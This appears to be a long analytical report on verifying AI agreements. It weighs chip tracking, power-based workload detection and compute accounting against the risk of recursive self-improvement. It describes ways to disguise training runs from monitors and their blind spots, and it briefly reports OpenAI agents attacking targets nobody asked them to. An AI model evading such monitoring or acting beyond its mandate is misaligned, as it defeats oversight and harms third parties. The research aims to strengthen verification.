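# Compute monitoring and recursive self-improvement: is verification research measuring the wrong things?

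## Verification, compute and AI that improves AI

AI verification means checking whether companies and countries keep the rules they have agreed to, such as a limit on the size of the models they train. Most research in the field is about how to find the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and how to confirm what those chips are doing. Critics object that this is the wrong thing to monitor if the main danger comes from AI systems that do AI research, because such research depends on better algorithms and more capable models, which can't be measured by counting chips.

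### Checking a party one does not trust

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, defines it by its outcome, as whatever gives one party justified confidence that another is complying. Verification is difficult because an outside verifier has to judge a system that somebody else operates. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, contrasts the verifier with a developer, who can examine its own model's internals and query it to find out whether it works as intended. The verifier faces all of the developer's technical problems as well as a problem of trust.

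Nuclear arms control shows how governments have checked compliance without taking each other's word for it. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped their long-range nuclear weapons. It let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which treaties call "national technical means", and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Scher traces both provisions back to SALT I, the first such agreement between Washington and Moscow. The method suits missiles because silos and submarines are large and few, and building more takes a big industrial effort.

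Leading AI systems now cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and run on extremely specialised hardware. The AI researcher David Krueger called that hardware "the main point for intervention" for international rules, in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians recorded by openparliament.ca. He said people used to think regulation was hopeless because AI was software that anybody could write on a laptop in a garage. Scher adds that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that only a handful of companies, among them TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung, fabricate cutting-edge chips. A verifier can therefore start by counting chips at the factory, but has no similar starting point for algorithms, which can be sent by email.

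### What "compute" refers to

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. People use the word for several quantities that a verifier has to distinguish. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. Research compute is the chip time used for experiments, data generation and the research work of AI agents, rather than for serving customers or the final training run. Aggregate compute is the total chip capacity of a company or country, regardless of use.

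A company with 100,000 chips might use 50,000 to serve customers, 30,000 for research and 20,000 for a training run that lasts three months. An inspector who counts the chips correctly learns the total but not how many go to each use. If the company moved 20,000 chips from customers to research, the count would stay the same. The move also would not affect whether the company exceeds a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some rule applies, because the threshold covers only the training run.

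AI progress also depends on how much capability developers get from each computing operation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles efficiency. One way to track this is to estimate how much compute it would now take to match an older model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. For GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether an improvement helps as much in large training runs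 as in small ones.

Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and over the following year its researchers find two improvements. The first cuts the compute needed to reach the same capability by a factor of 1.5, and the second cuts it by a factor of 2. These factors are called compute multipliers, and if the improvements don't interfere with each other, their combined multiplier is 3. If the developer repeats the 10²⁵ run with the new methods, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵, and the model should be about as capable as one trained with three times the operations and last year's methods. The developer could instead match last year's model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

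### The loop

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the process can just as well involve a whole research organisation of AI agents, humans, automated tests and data centres as a single program rewriting its own code.

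Recursive self-improvement could begin when a company has a model that can do some of the work of AI research, from engineering (writing code for experiments, fixing bugs, building datasets) to science (choosing hypotheses, designing experiments, allocating chips among ideas). Many copies of the model would work with the human staff to find better training methods, raising algorithmic efficiency. The company could then use those methods to train a more capable model, even without buying new chips. The new model would also be a better researcher, so the next round of improvements would arrive sooner or be larger, and the cycle would repeat.

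Whether this speeds up or peters out depends on how strong each link is. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition in terms of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of the models. With human labour and training compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself when

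$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below one, because ideas become harder to find. The second term is the loop, which multiplies how much a gain in efficiency raises capability by how much a gain in capability speeds up research. In a hypothetical case, the first term is 0.5, a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a one per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.6 per cent. The sum is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, and growth slows down over time. If better agents raise the 0.6 to 1.2, the sum becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up, even with no additional chips or researchers.

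Cunningham and colleagues call this second case self-sustaining acceleration, and their rough calibration of September 2026 suggests the loop was not yet strong enough to produce it. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The elasticities can also change. If agents become very good at coding but each idea still needs a slow experiment on scarce chips, the link from capability to research weakens and the acceleration can stop.

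Recursive self-improvement differs from the ordinary growth of AI, in which companies buy more chips every year and train larger models on them. That growth needs a constant supply of money and hardware from outside, though the two overlap, since better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Recursive self-improvement also differs from the mere use of AI in research, which is already routine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. One participant from a leading AI company described generating around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. This is a real saving of labour, but it does not show that such savings compound.

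The workshop's participants often talked past each other on this, which Toner and colleagues attribute to different views of how automation unfolds. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the productivity boost climbs from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond. The second starts the same way, but each advance yields too little to drive the next, so research ends up highly automated while capabilities level off. The third applies Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that the parts of a process that cannot be sped up come to take most of the time. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly, the remaining quarter would still limit the overall gain to fourfold. In the fourth, humans keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance,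 because progress would look the same before reaching a bottleneck as it would if there were none.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets separate thresholds for automation and acceleration. AI agents count as automating most of a lab's research when losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the lab's engineers and researchers. The acceleration threshold is reached when agents can improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. A lab could pass the first threshold without ever reaching the second. The paper also describes how agents might improve rapidly, either by inventing better algorithms or by generating ever better training data for themselves while their learning method stays fixed.

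Not everyone thinks recursive self-improvement deserves this much attention. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls it speculative and counts the intelligence explosion among the promises of the AI boom.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July. The signatories warned that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked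 the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean managing when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability. On that reading, controlling compute is at most a means of managing when AIs pass that level.

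In September Anthropic's chief executive followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading AI company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He called the evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

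A second essay, on 30 November, proposed rules that apply more directly to AI that improves AI. According to the summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. To check whether a company has waited, an outsider has to know which model its research agents were using on a given day.

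### The critique

Much of the planning for verification still focuses on hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, answered the July letter with 23 recommendations to US policymakers. It wants companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research, but its programme for verification technology includes testbeds for AI hardware, a fully verifiable data centre and better compute monitoring by intelligence agencies. The critique is aimed at priorities like these. It has four premises and a conclusion, drawn from several writers, not all of whom would accept the whole argument.

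1. *The danger to be governed is the research loop.* The letter and Amodei's essay both worry about AI development that outruns people's ability to understand and control the results. A large model that does no research, or a large data centre that serves customers, is not what they have in mind.

2. *The loop runs on algorithms and model ability more than on total hardware.* Scher argues that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through data and algorithms. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, too, the loop can turn while training compute stands still.

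3. *Hardware monitoring cannot see these things.* A chip count gives capacity, and a record of a training run gives operations. Neither reveals how much capability a developer gets from each operation, or how good its models are at research. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility, as a more speculative one, that far more efficient methods could make training-compute thresholds obsolete.

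4. *Other things can be measured well enough to replace hardware monitoring or supplement it.* Toner and colleagues list candidates inside the companies: how spending divides between staff, experiments and AI agents, how large the tasks are that researchers hand over to AI, what compute multipliers the company has found, and how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check what share of compute goes to customers and to safety work, adjust those shares by capability scores, and perhaps allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research.

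Verification research should put less effort into finding and monitoring chips and more into measuring what the chips are used for, what the models can do and how fast AI research is progressing.

The word "supplement" in the fourth premise allows a weaker conclusion than "replace" would. Scher, who supplies much of the second premise, holds that a durable halt needs both chip controls and limits on research. A critic of the second premise can reply that a cap on hardware would slow the loop even if inspectors never observed it directly. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth still has to rely on hardware monitoring, because nothing better is available.

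## What current verification research checks: chips, sites and workloads

Most designs for verifying an AI agreement focus on AI chips. A verifier finds out where the chips are, checks that they stay there, measures their activity, and tests whether their owner has described their work truthfully. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) organised the field around three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that model evaluations are authentic, including that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, and they assumed that a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection.

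Baker and colleagues start from what companies declare about their chips and how they use them. A verifier must then check that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known sites did no undeclared work, and that no hidden sites exist. They propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four checks by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A rational cheat would exploit whichever check is weakest, so the regime is about as strong as that check.

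*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable today to speculative. The table below uses these ratings for the signals that chips give off. The other estimates of feasibility and development time come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024).

| Step | What the verifier observes | Claim it can support | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
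| Locating chips | Registry entries, factory output, reply times to pings | No large stock of chips sits outside declared sites | Registry: high feasibility, under 1 year. Pings: high, 2–4 years |
| Inspecting sites | Serial numbers, camera footage, network equipment | The declared chips are present, stay put and have limited links to other chips | High, under 1 year; jointly monitored exits under 2 years |
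| Reading signals | Power draw, network traffic, counts of operations | How hard the chips worked, and when | Coarse power monitoring: deployable. Tamper-resistant meters on chips: need R&D |
| Classifying the workload | Patterns in those signals | The chips were training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing neither | High, under 2 years, if inspectors can first record approved work |
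| Re-running samples | Logs, saved models, data, results of the repeat | The declared work really happened | Medium, 1–5 years |

### Locating chips

A registry could record new chips at the fabrication plants, of which there are fewer than 20, and then every later sale and move. Older chips are harder to register because millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central record. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Advances in distributed training will also let several small sites work as one.

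A chip can also help prove its location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together narrow down the region. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 chip holds such a key, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states.

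Export controls have brought location checks into commercial use before any treaty has. According to *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026), Nvidia will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to run software called Fleet Intelligence, which confirms which Nvidia chips a provider has and where they are, so that the US Commerce Department can carry out audits. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in December that the company will also send inspectors to customers' sites.

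A month earlier, people still disputed whether such checks were feasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors a bill to make them mandatory, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could comply. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that the chip industry's trade association had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's programme shows that location checks can work as a business requirement, but it is aimed at smugglers, who have far fewer resources than a government that controls the building and the machines in it.

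### Inspecting sites

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips and the operator has secretly moved 1,000 of them, or 2 per cent, elsewhere. If an inspector asks to see 200 serial numbers chosen at random, the probability that all of them are in place is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 per cent, so the inspection has about a 98 per cent chance of exposing the move. Cameras and guarded exits then have to keep the chips there between visits. Scher and Thiergart cite START, the 1991 predecessor of New START, as a precedent for this kind of continuous monitoring.

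An inspector can also check how the chips connect to each other. In a large training run, groups of chips work on different batches of data and constantly exchange gradients, the lists of corrections each group has calculated for the model. A gradient holds one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, each exchange for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, while a page of generated text takes a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links out of it. The pods could still generate text for customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

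They consider a bandwidth limit one of the best options if countries need verification soon, because it requires no access to anyone's code. Its drawbacks include slowing down work with images and video, and better distributed training methods could defeat it. It also does little to restrict small experiments, since a research team could train a small model inside a single pod.

### Reading signals from the chips

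The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Ansari regards these as the cheapest way to meter compute, but also the weakest against a dishonest operator, who can access them through the firmware. A more tamper-resistant proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each checking that the chip has authorised usage left. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another proposal would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years needed before enough chips have them.

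Baker and colleagues doubt that manufacturers will easily make security features on AI chips trustworthy. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's similar security technologies. Fixing a flaw in the silicon may require a new chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The paper therefore bases two of its verification layers on devices outside the chip, which both sides can examine before installation. These devices have to infer the chip's activity from outside, so they have larger margins of error. The most thorough network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that links chips together.

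Newer work takes measurements further from the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) monitors the link between a data centre and the outside world, treating the whole cluster as one unit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a large training run in the total power draw behind a single meter. It models the load as one dominant run on top of smaller training runs and fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models. This division makes sense for a treaty that limits large runs, but it is awkward for anybody worried about AI research, because the method treats small training experiments as background.

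### Telling training from inference

In April 2026 Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Experiments published that autumn reported some, at least for a single chip. They rely on training and inference having different patterns of power use. In training, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to calculate corrections, and then updates the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass. The update depends mostly on memory rather than arithmetic, so power draw dips briefly and recognisably.

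Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They fitted a classifier to 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in the data used to fit it. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. After being fitted to examples of the other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule aimed at the training update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

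The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat would need at most about three times as long to train. Scher and Thiergart want cheating to take more than a hundred times as long. A state could tolerate the smaller slowdown, so deterring it has to depend on detection.

A monitor can instead learn what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on an H200 GPU in November. The monitor needs no examples of forbidden work, so a verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might cheat. Kimpson recorded the GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours. On the test day, 188 episodes of training, some as short as five seconds, alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected every episode, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8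 hours of permitted work.

The monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. Including a little training in the recording was worse, because the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so nothing revealed the mistake. A verifier can test a monitor by feeding it known training, which exposes some of these silent failures but not all.

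Both experiments used hardware from Amodo Design, whose Side Channel Cloud gives researchers remote access to chips with sensors attached. Both used one chip at a time, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Neither tested detection against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise in response to the detector.

Even a perfect workload classifier would only distinguish broad categories such as training and inference. Baker and colleagues count workload classification among their supplementary methods because these categories are too coarse to complete any of their four checks. This limitation matters more once AI does research, because running a customer service chatbot and running a thousand agents that write code for the next model both count as inference.

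### Re-running declared work

To learn more than the type of work, a verifier can repeat some of it. The developer records a training run's code, data, settings and random seeds, and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model taken at intervals. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the saved copy. This happens in a data centre that both sides trust to release only the result of the check, so the developer's secrets stay inside. Once the verifier knows it has the right model, the same facility could run evaluations on it.

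A developer might be able to fake a record of training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues call for further tests to catch this. No such trusted facility was ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they considered it "a tall order". A more recent design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is meant to require less trust. Network taps record the traffic, and the operator commits to the evidence in advance without revealing it. The verifier later demands a random part of the evidence, which is checked in a secure environment.

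Re-running feeds into what both papers call compute accounting. The verifier adds up the chip-hours of all the work it has confirmed, subtracts them from the site's capacity, and checks whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which complicates the sum. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations while its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could hide forbidden work in gaps like this.

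### A treaty built on chip tracking

A later MIRI group combined these steps in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft argues for caution because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Rising efficiency is also its reason for restricting some research directly.

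The training limits depend entirely on tracking chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, the coalition would follow new ones from the factory, and monitors would check what all of them are doing. To see how good the tracking has to be, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. A run at the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which a single eight-chip server could supply in 36 days.

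A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a month. If the verifier can't account for 1 per cent of them, that is enough for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they expect measurements from outside the chip to work best where fairly large margins of error are acceptable. The draft treaty leaves little room for such margins. Bandwidth limits would help, because chips that can't take part in a large run don't need this accounting. But the limits would only delay a forbidden run. At the same speed, one pod of 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months.

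### Why researchers start with chips

These researchers start with compute because a verifier can account for it with the least intrusion, though none of them thinks it is the whole problem. Baker and colleagues considered electricity and algorithms as alternatives, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data have a far smaller physical footprint than chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also argues that control over hardware should remain relevant even if training methods change or chips become a smaller part of the cost, because AI has to run on hardware of some kind.

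Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring chips could also rule out secret dangerous development, if a verifier can account for nearly every AI chip and show that it is doing something permitted. Testing one model or interviewing one researcher cannot provide that assurance. This approach would cover AI research too, if the research needs many chips and the verifier can recognise it.

### What low-tech methods can already do

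Much of this could begin without new technology. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace technical advances. Inspectors who can read the code running on a chip don't need to measure its electrical current to identify training, and a verifier can confirm from outside that a data centre has no power. Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't need new technology either. Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if countries implemented it today, although they admit that the political will does not exist.

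Harack and colleagues appear to contradict this. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations, and that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their plan requires purpose-built verification devices in data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. But they assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work without exposing it. A slowdown that allowed intrusive inspections, or simply required chips to be turned off, would be much easier to verify. Which view applies depends on how much secrecy governments would give up.

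The methods that rely on people work less well when fewer people are involved. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, each of whom might reveal a violation. As AI takes over research and engineering, a company will need fewer people to break the rules, so these methods, the cheapest layer of verification, will weaken under the conditions that worry the critics. Some people would probably still be involved, for instance in building and maintaining data centres.

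### Is the charge of misdirection fair?

Current verification research largely focuses on chips, sites and workloads. Scher and Thiergart's tables of mechanisms have 37 entries for locating chips and 34 for ruling out large training runs, compared with 14 for evaluations and 29 for policy goals in general. The categories are loose, since some entries appear more than once and the chip-locating goal includes keeping track of experts. Half of Baker and colleagues' verification layers rely on people, but only one of their ten implementation appendices, on whistleblowers, does. Harack and colleagues give personnel about two of the 34 pages in their survey of verification components, and model evaluation a three-page appendix. Ansari deliberately focuses on hardware. None of the four has a chapter on measuring the pace of AI research.

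A verification workshop in May 2026 had a similar emphasis and brought together over 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) covers confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analogue sensors and formal verification, all ways to obtain trustworthy evidence about a computation.

The charge is less fair if it means that these researchers think the chips themselves are the danger. Scher and Thiergart write that they chose their goals mainly to illustrate the available methods. They say the size of a training run is a proxy that is unlikely to remain sufficient, and describe evaluations as "a more direct measure of AI capabilities progress than compute thresholds". Baker and colleagues want to examine hardware mainly to establish which models, data and code a company has used, so that somebody can test them. The alternatives need this groundwork too, because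 an evaluator who tests the model a company hands over can't tell from the test whether the company is running a stronger one in another building.

The critics have a stronger case on scale and purpose. Baker and colleagues say their methods may not cover small uses of compute, so a programme of small experiments could go undetected even if every layer worked as intended. A rule about AI that improves AI would also require telling research apart from all other workloads, whereas the most advanced prototypes distinguish training from inference.

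## Training-compute limits and gains in algorithmic efficiency

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer can use to train one model. The cap limits the model's capability only if the capability gained per operation stays about the same, and by most estimates it grows several-fold every year.

A permanent cap would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale by merging their results on 38 benchmarks. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms and data would have produced about 0.3 of those points on the central estimate, so a cap would have removed a little under half of the yearly gain. But the estimate of the fixed-compute gain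 ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so a cap could have removed between a tenth and four-fifths of the yearly gain.

This arithmetic assumes that researchers under a cap would keep finding improvements as quickly as before. It also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and the main estimates range from 3× to 60× a year.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

An outsider needs to know when each model came out, how capable it is and how much compute went into training it. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers mostly work with estimates.

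The simpler method is to choose a capability level and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it. If that record falls from 10²⁵ operations to 2 × 10²⁴ in a year, efficiency has risen fivefold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this method "lines on a graph" in a 2026 overview of the evidence, and warns that each line runs through only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models alone gives an absurd yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

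The other method is to fit an equation. Ho and colleagues use

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The parameter k is the return to extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models released by Meta. Models in one family share a training recipe, so the differences in their capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. After such a rise, a developer can reach the same C with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168, which means dividing the compute by

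$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 5.9$$

or about 6 every year.

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their overall range is 1× to 50×. When they instead followed the models with the best algorithms and data, whether or not those models were the most capable, their central estimate rose to about 9×.

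### Why the estimates differ

The lowest of the main figures, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Epoch AI's overview gives it a 95 per cent interval of 1.5× to 64×. The figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because companies now get much of their models' ability from later stages of training. None of the estimates fully captures those stages, because there is hardly any public data on how much compute they use.

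The highest figures describe catching up, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Unlike the first developer, followers know that the capability is reachable, may have heard how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leader's model wrote. Epoch AI's overview includes an analysis of this kind for models released between 2023 and 2025. It fits a trend line at each of a dozen capability levels, and the median line shows a gain of 16× a year. Averaging the lines, with more weight on the levels that the analyst trusted more, gives 57× a year.

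Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 explain at most a small part of this result, although one critic objected that they drove it. Many people believe that their developers used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a comparison starts from an inefficient model, the next competent model to reach the same level makes the efficiency gain look larger than it is. But removing both models only lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

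Missing data are a bigger problem. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute, but the analysis had to leave it out because there was no good estimate of its compute. Including o1 could have flattened the line at that level. The slopes of the individual lines also range from 2× to 30,000× a year, and one line rests on two models released five weeks apart. Taking other evidence into account, the author guessed 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. The analysis provides good evidence that catching up is faster than 3× a year, but its support for any particular rate is weak.

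The 2024 paper's estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to Epoch AI's overview, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The overview's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×.

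### How much of the gain comes from data

If training efficiency improved 10× a year, it would improve a million-fold in six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs look too similar to account for a gain that large. Better data probably explain much of the gain. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Companies now filter their data heavily, generate synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data.

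Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability and took 3 per cent of the compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from that earlier training. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason and still found gains of 6× a year, so distillation can't explain all of the gains.

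*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, attributes much less of the progress to the core learning algorithm. It estimates that all improvements to the algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), amount to less than 10×, or about 30 per cent a year. The writer disclaims any expertise in training language models, but checks the estimate against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. The post roughly divides this fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from fitting the software to the hardware, and 8× from better data.

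Excluding hardware, the remaining gain is about 100× in seven years, or just under 2× a year. The post's author expects that better data played a major role, because the tests measure reasoning and knowledge rather than how well a model predicts text.

What a cap can achieve depends partly on where the efficiency gains come from. Distillation can help a small training run match an existing model, but it cannot by itself help a developer surpass that model. Catch-up rates are therefore the right ones for estimating how soon small runs will match today's models, while the lower frontier rates are better for judging whether developers under a cap could surpass today's best model.

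### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Suppose that 10²⁶ operations buy a certain level of capability today. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the same level will take 10²⁶/gᵗ operations after t years. It will take 10²⁴ operations, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new runs, once gᵗ = 100. Solving for t gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

For a fall to 10²⁵ operations, ln 10 replaces ln 100 and every period is half as long.

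| Gain per year (g) | Where the figure comes from | Years until 10²⁵ is enough | Years until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
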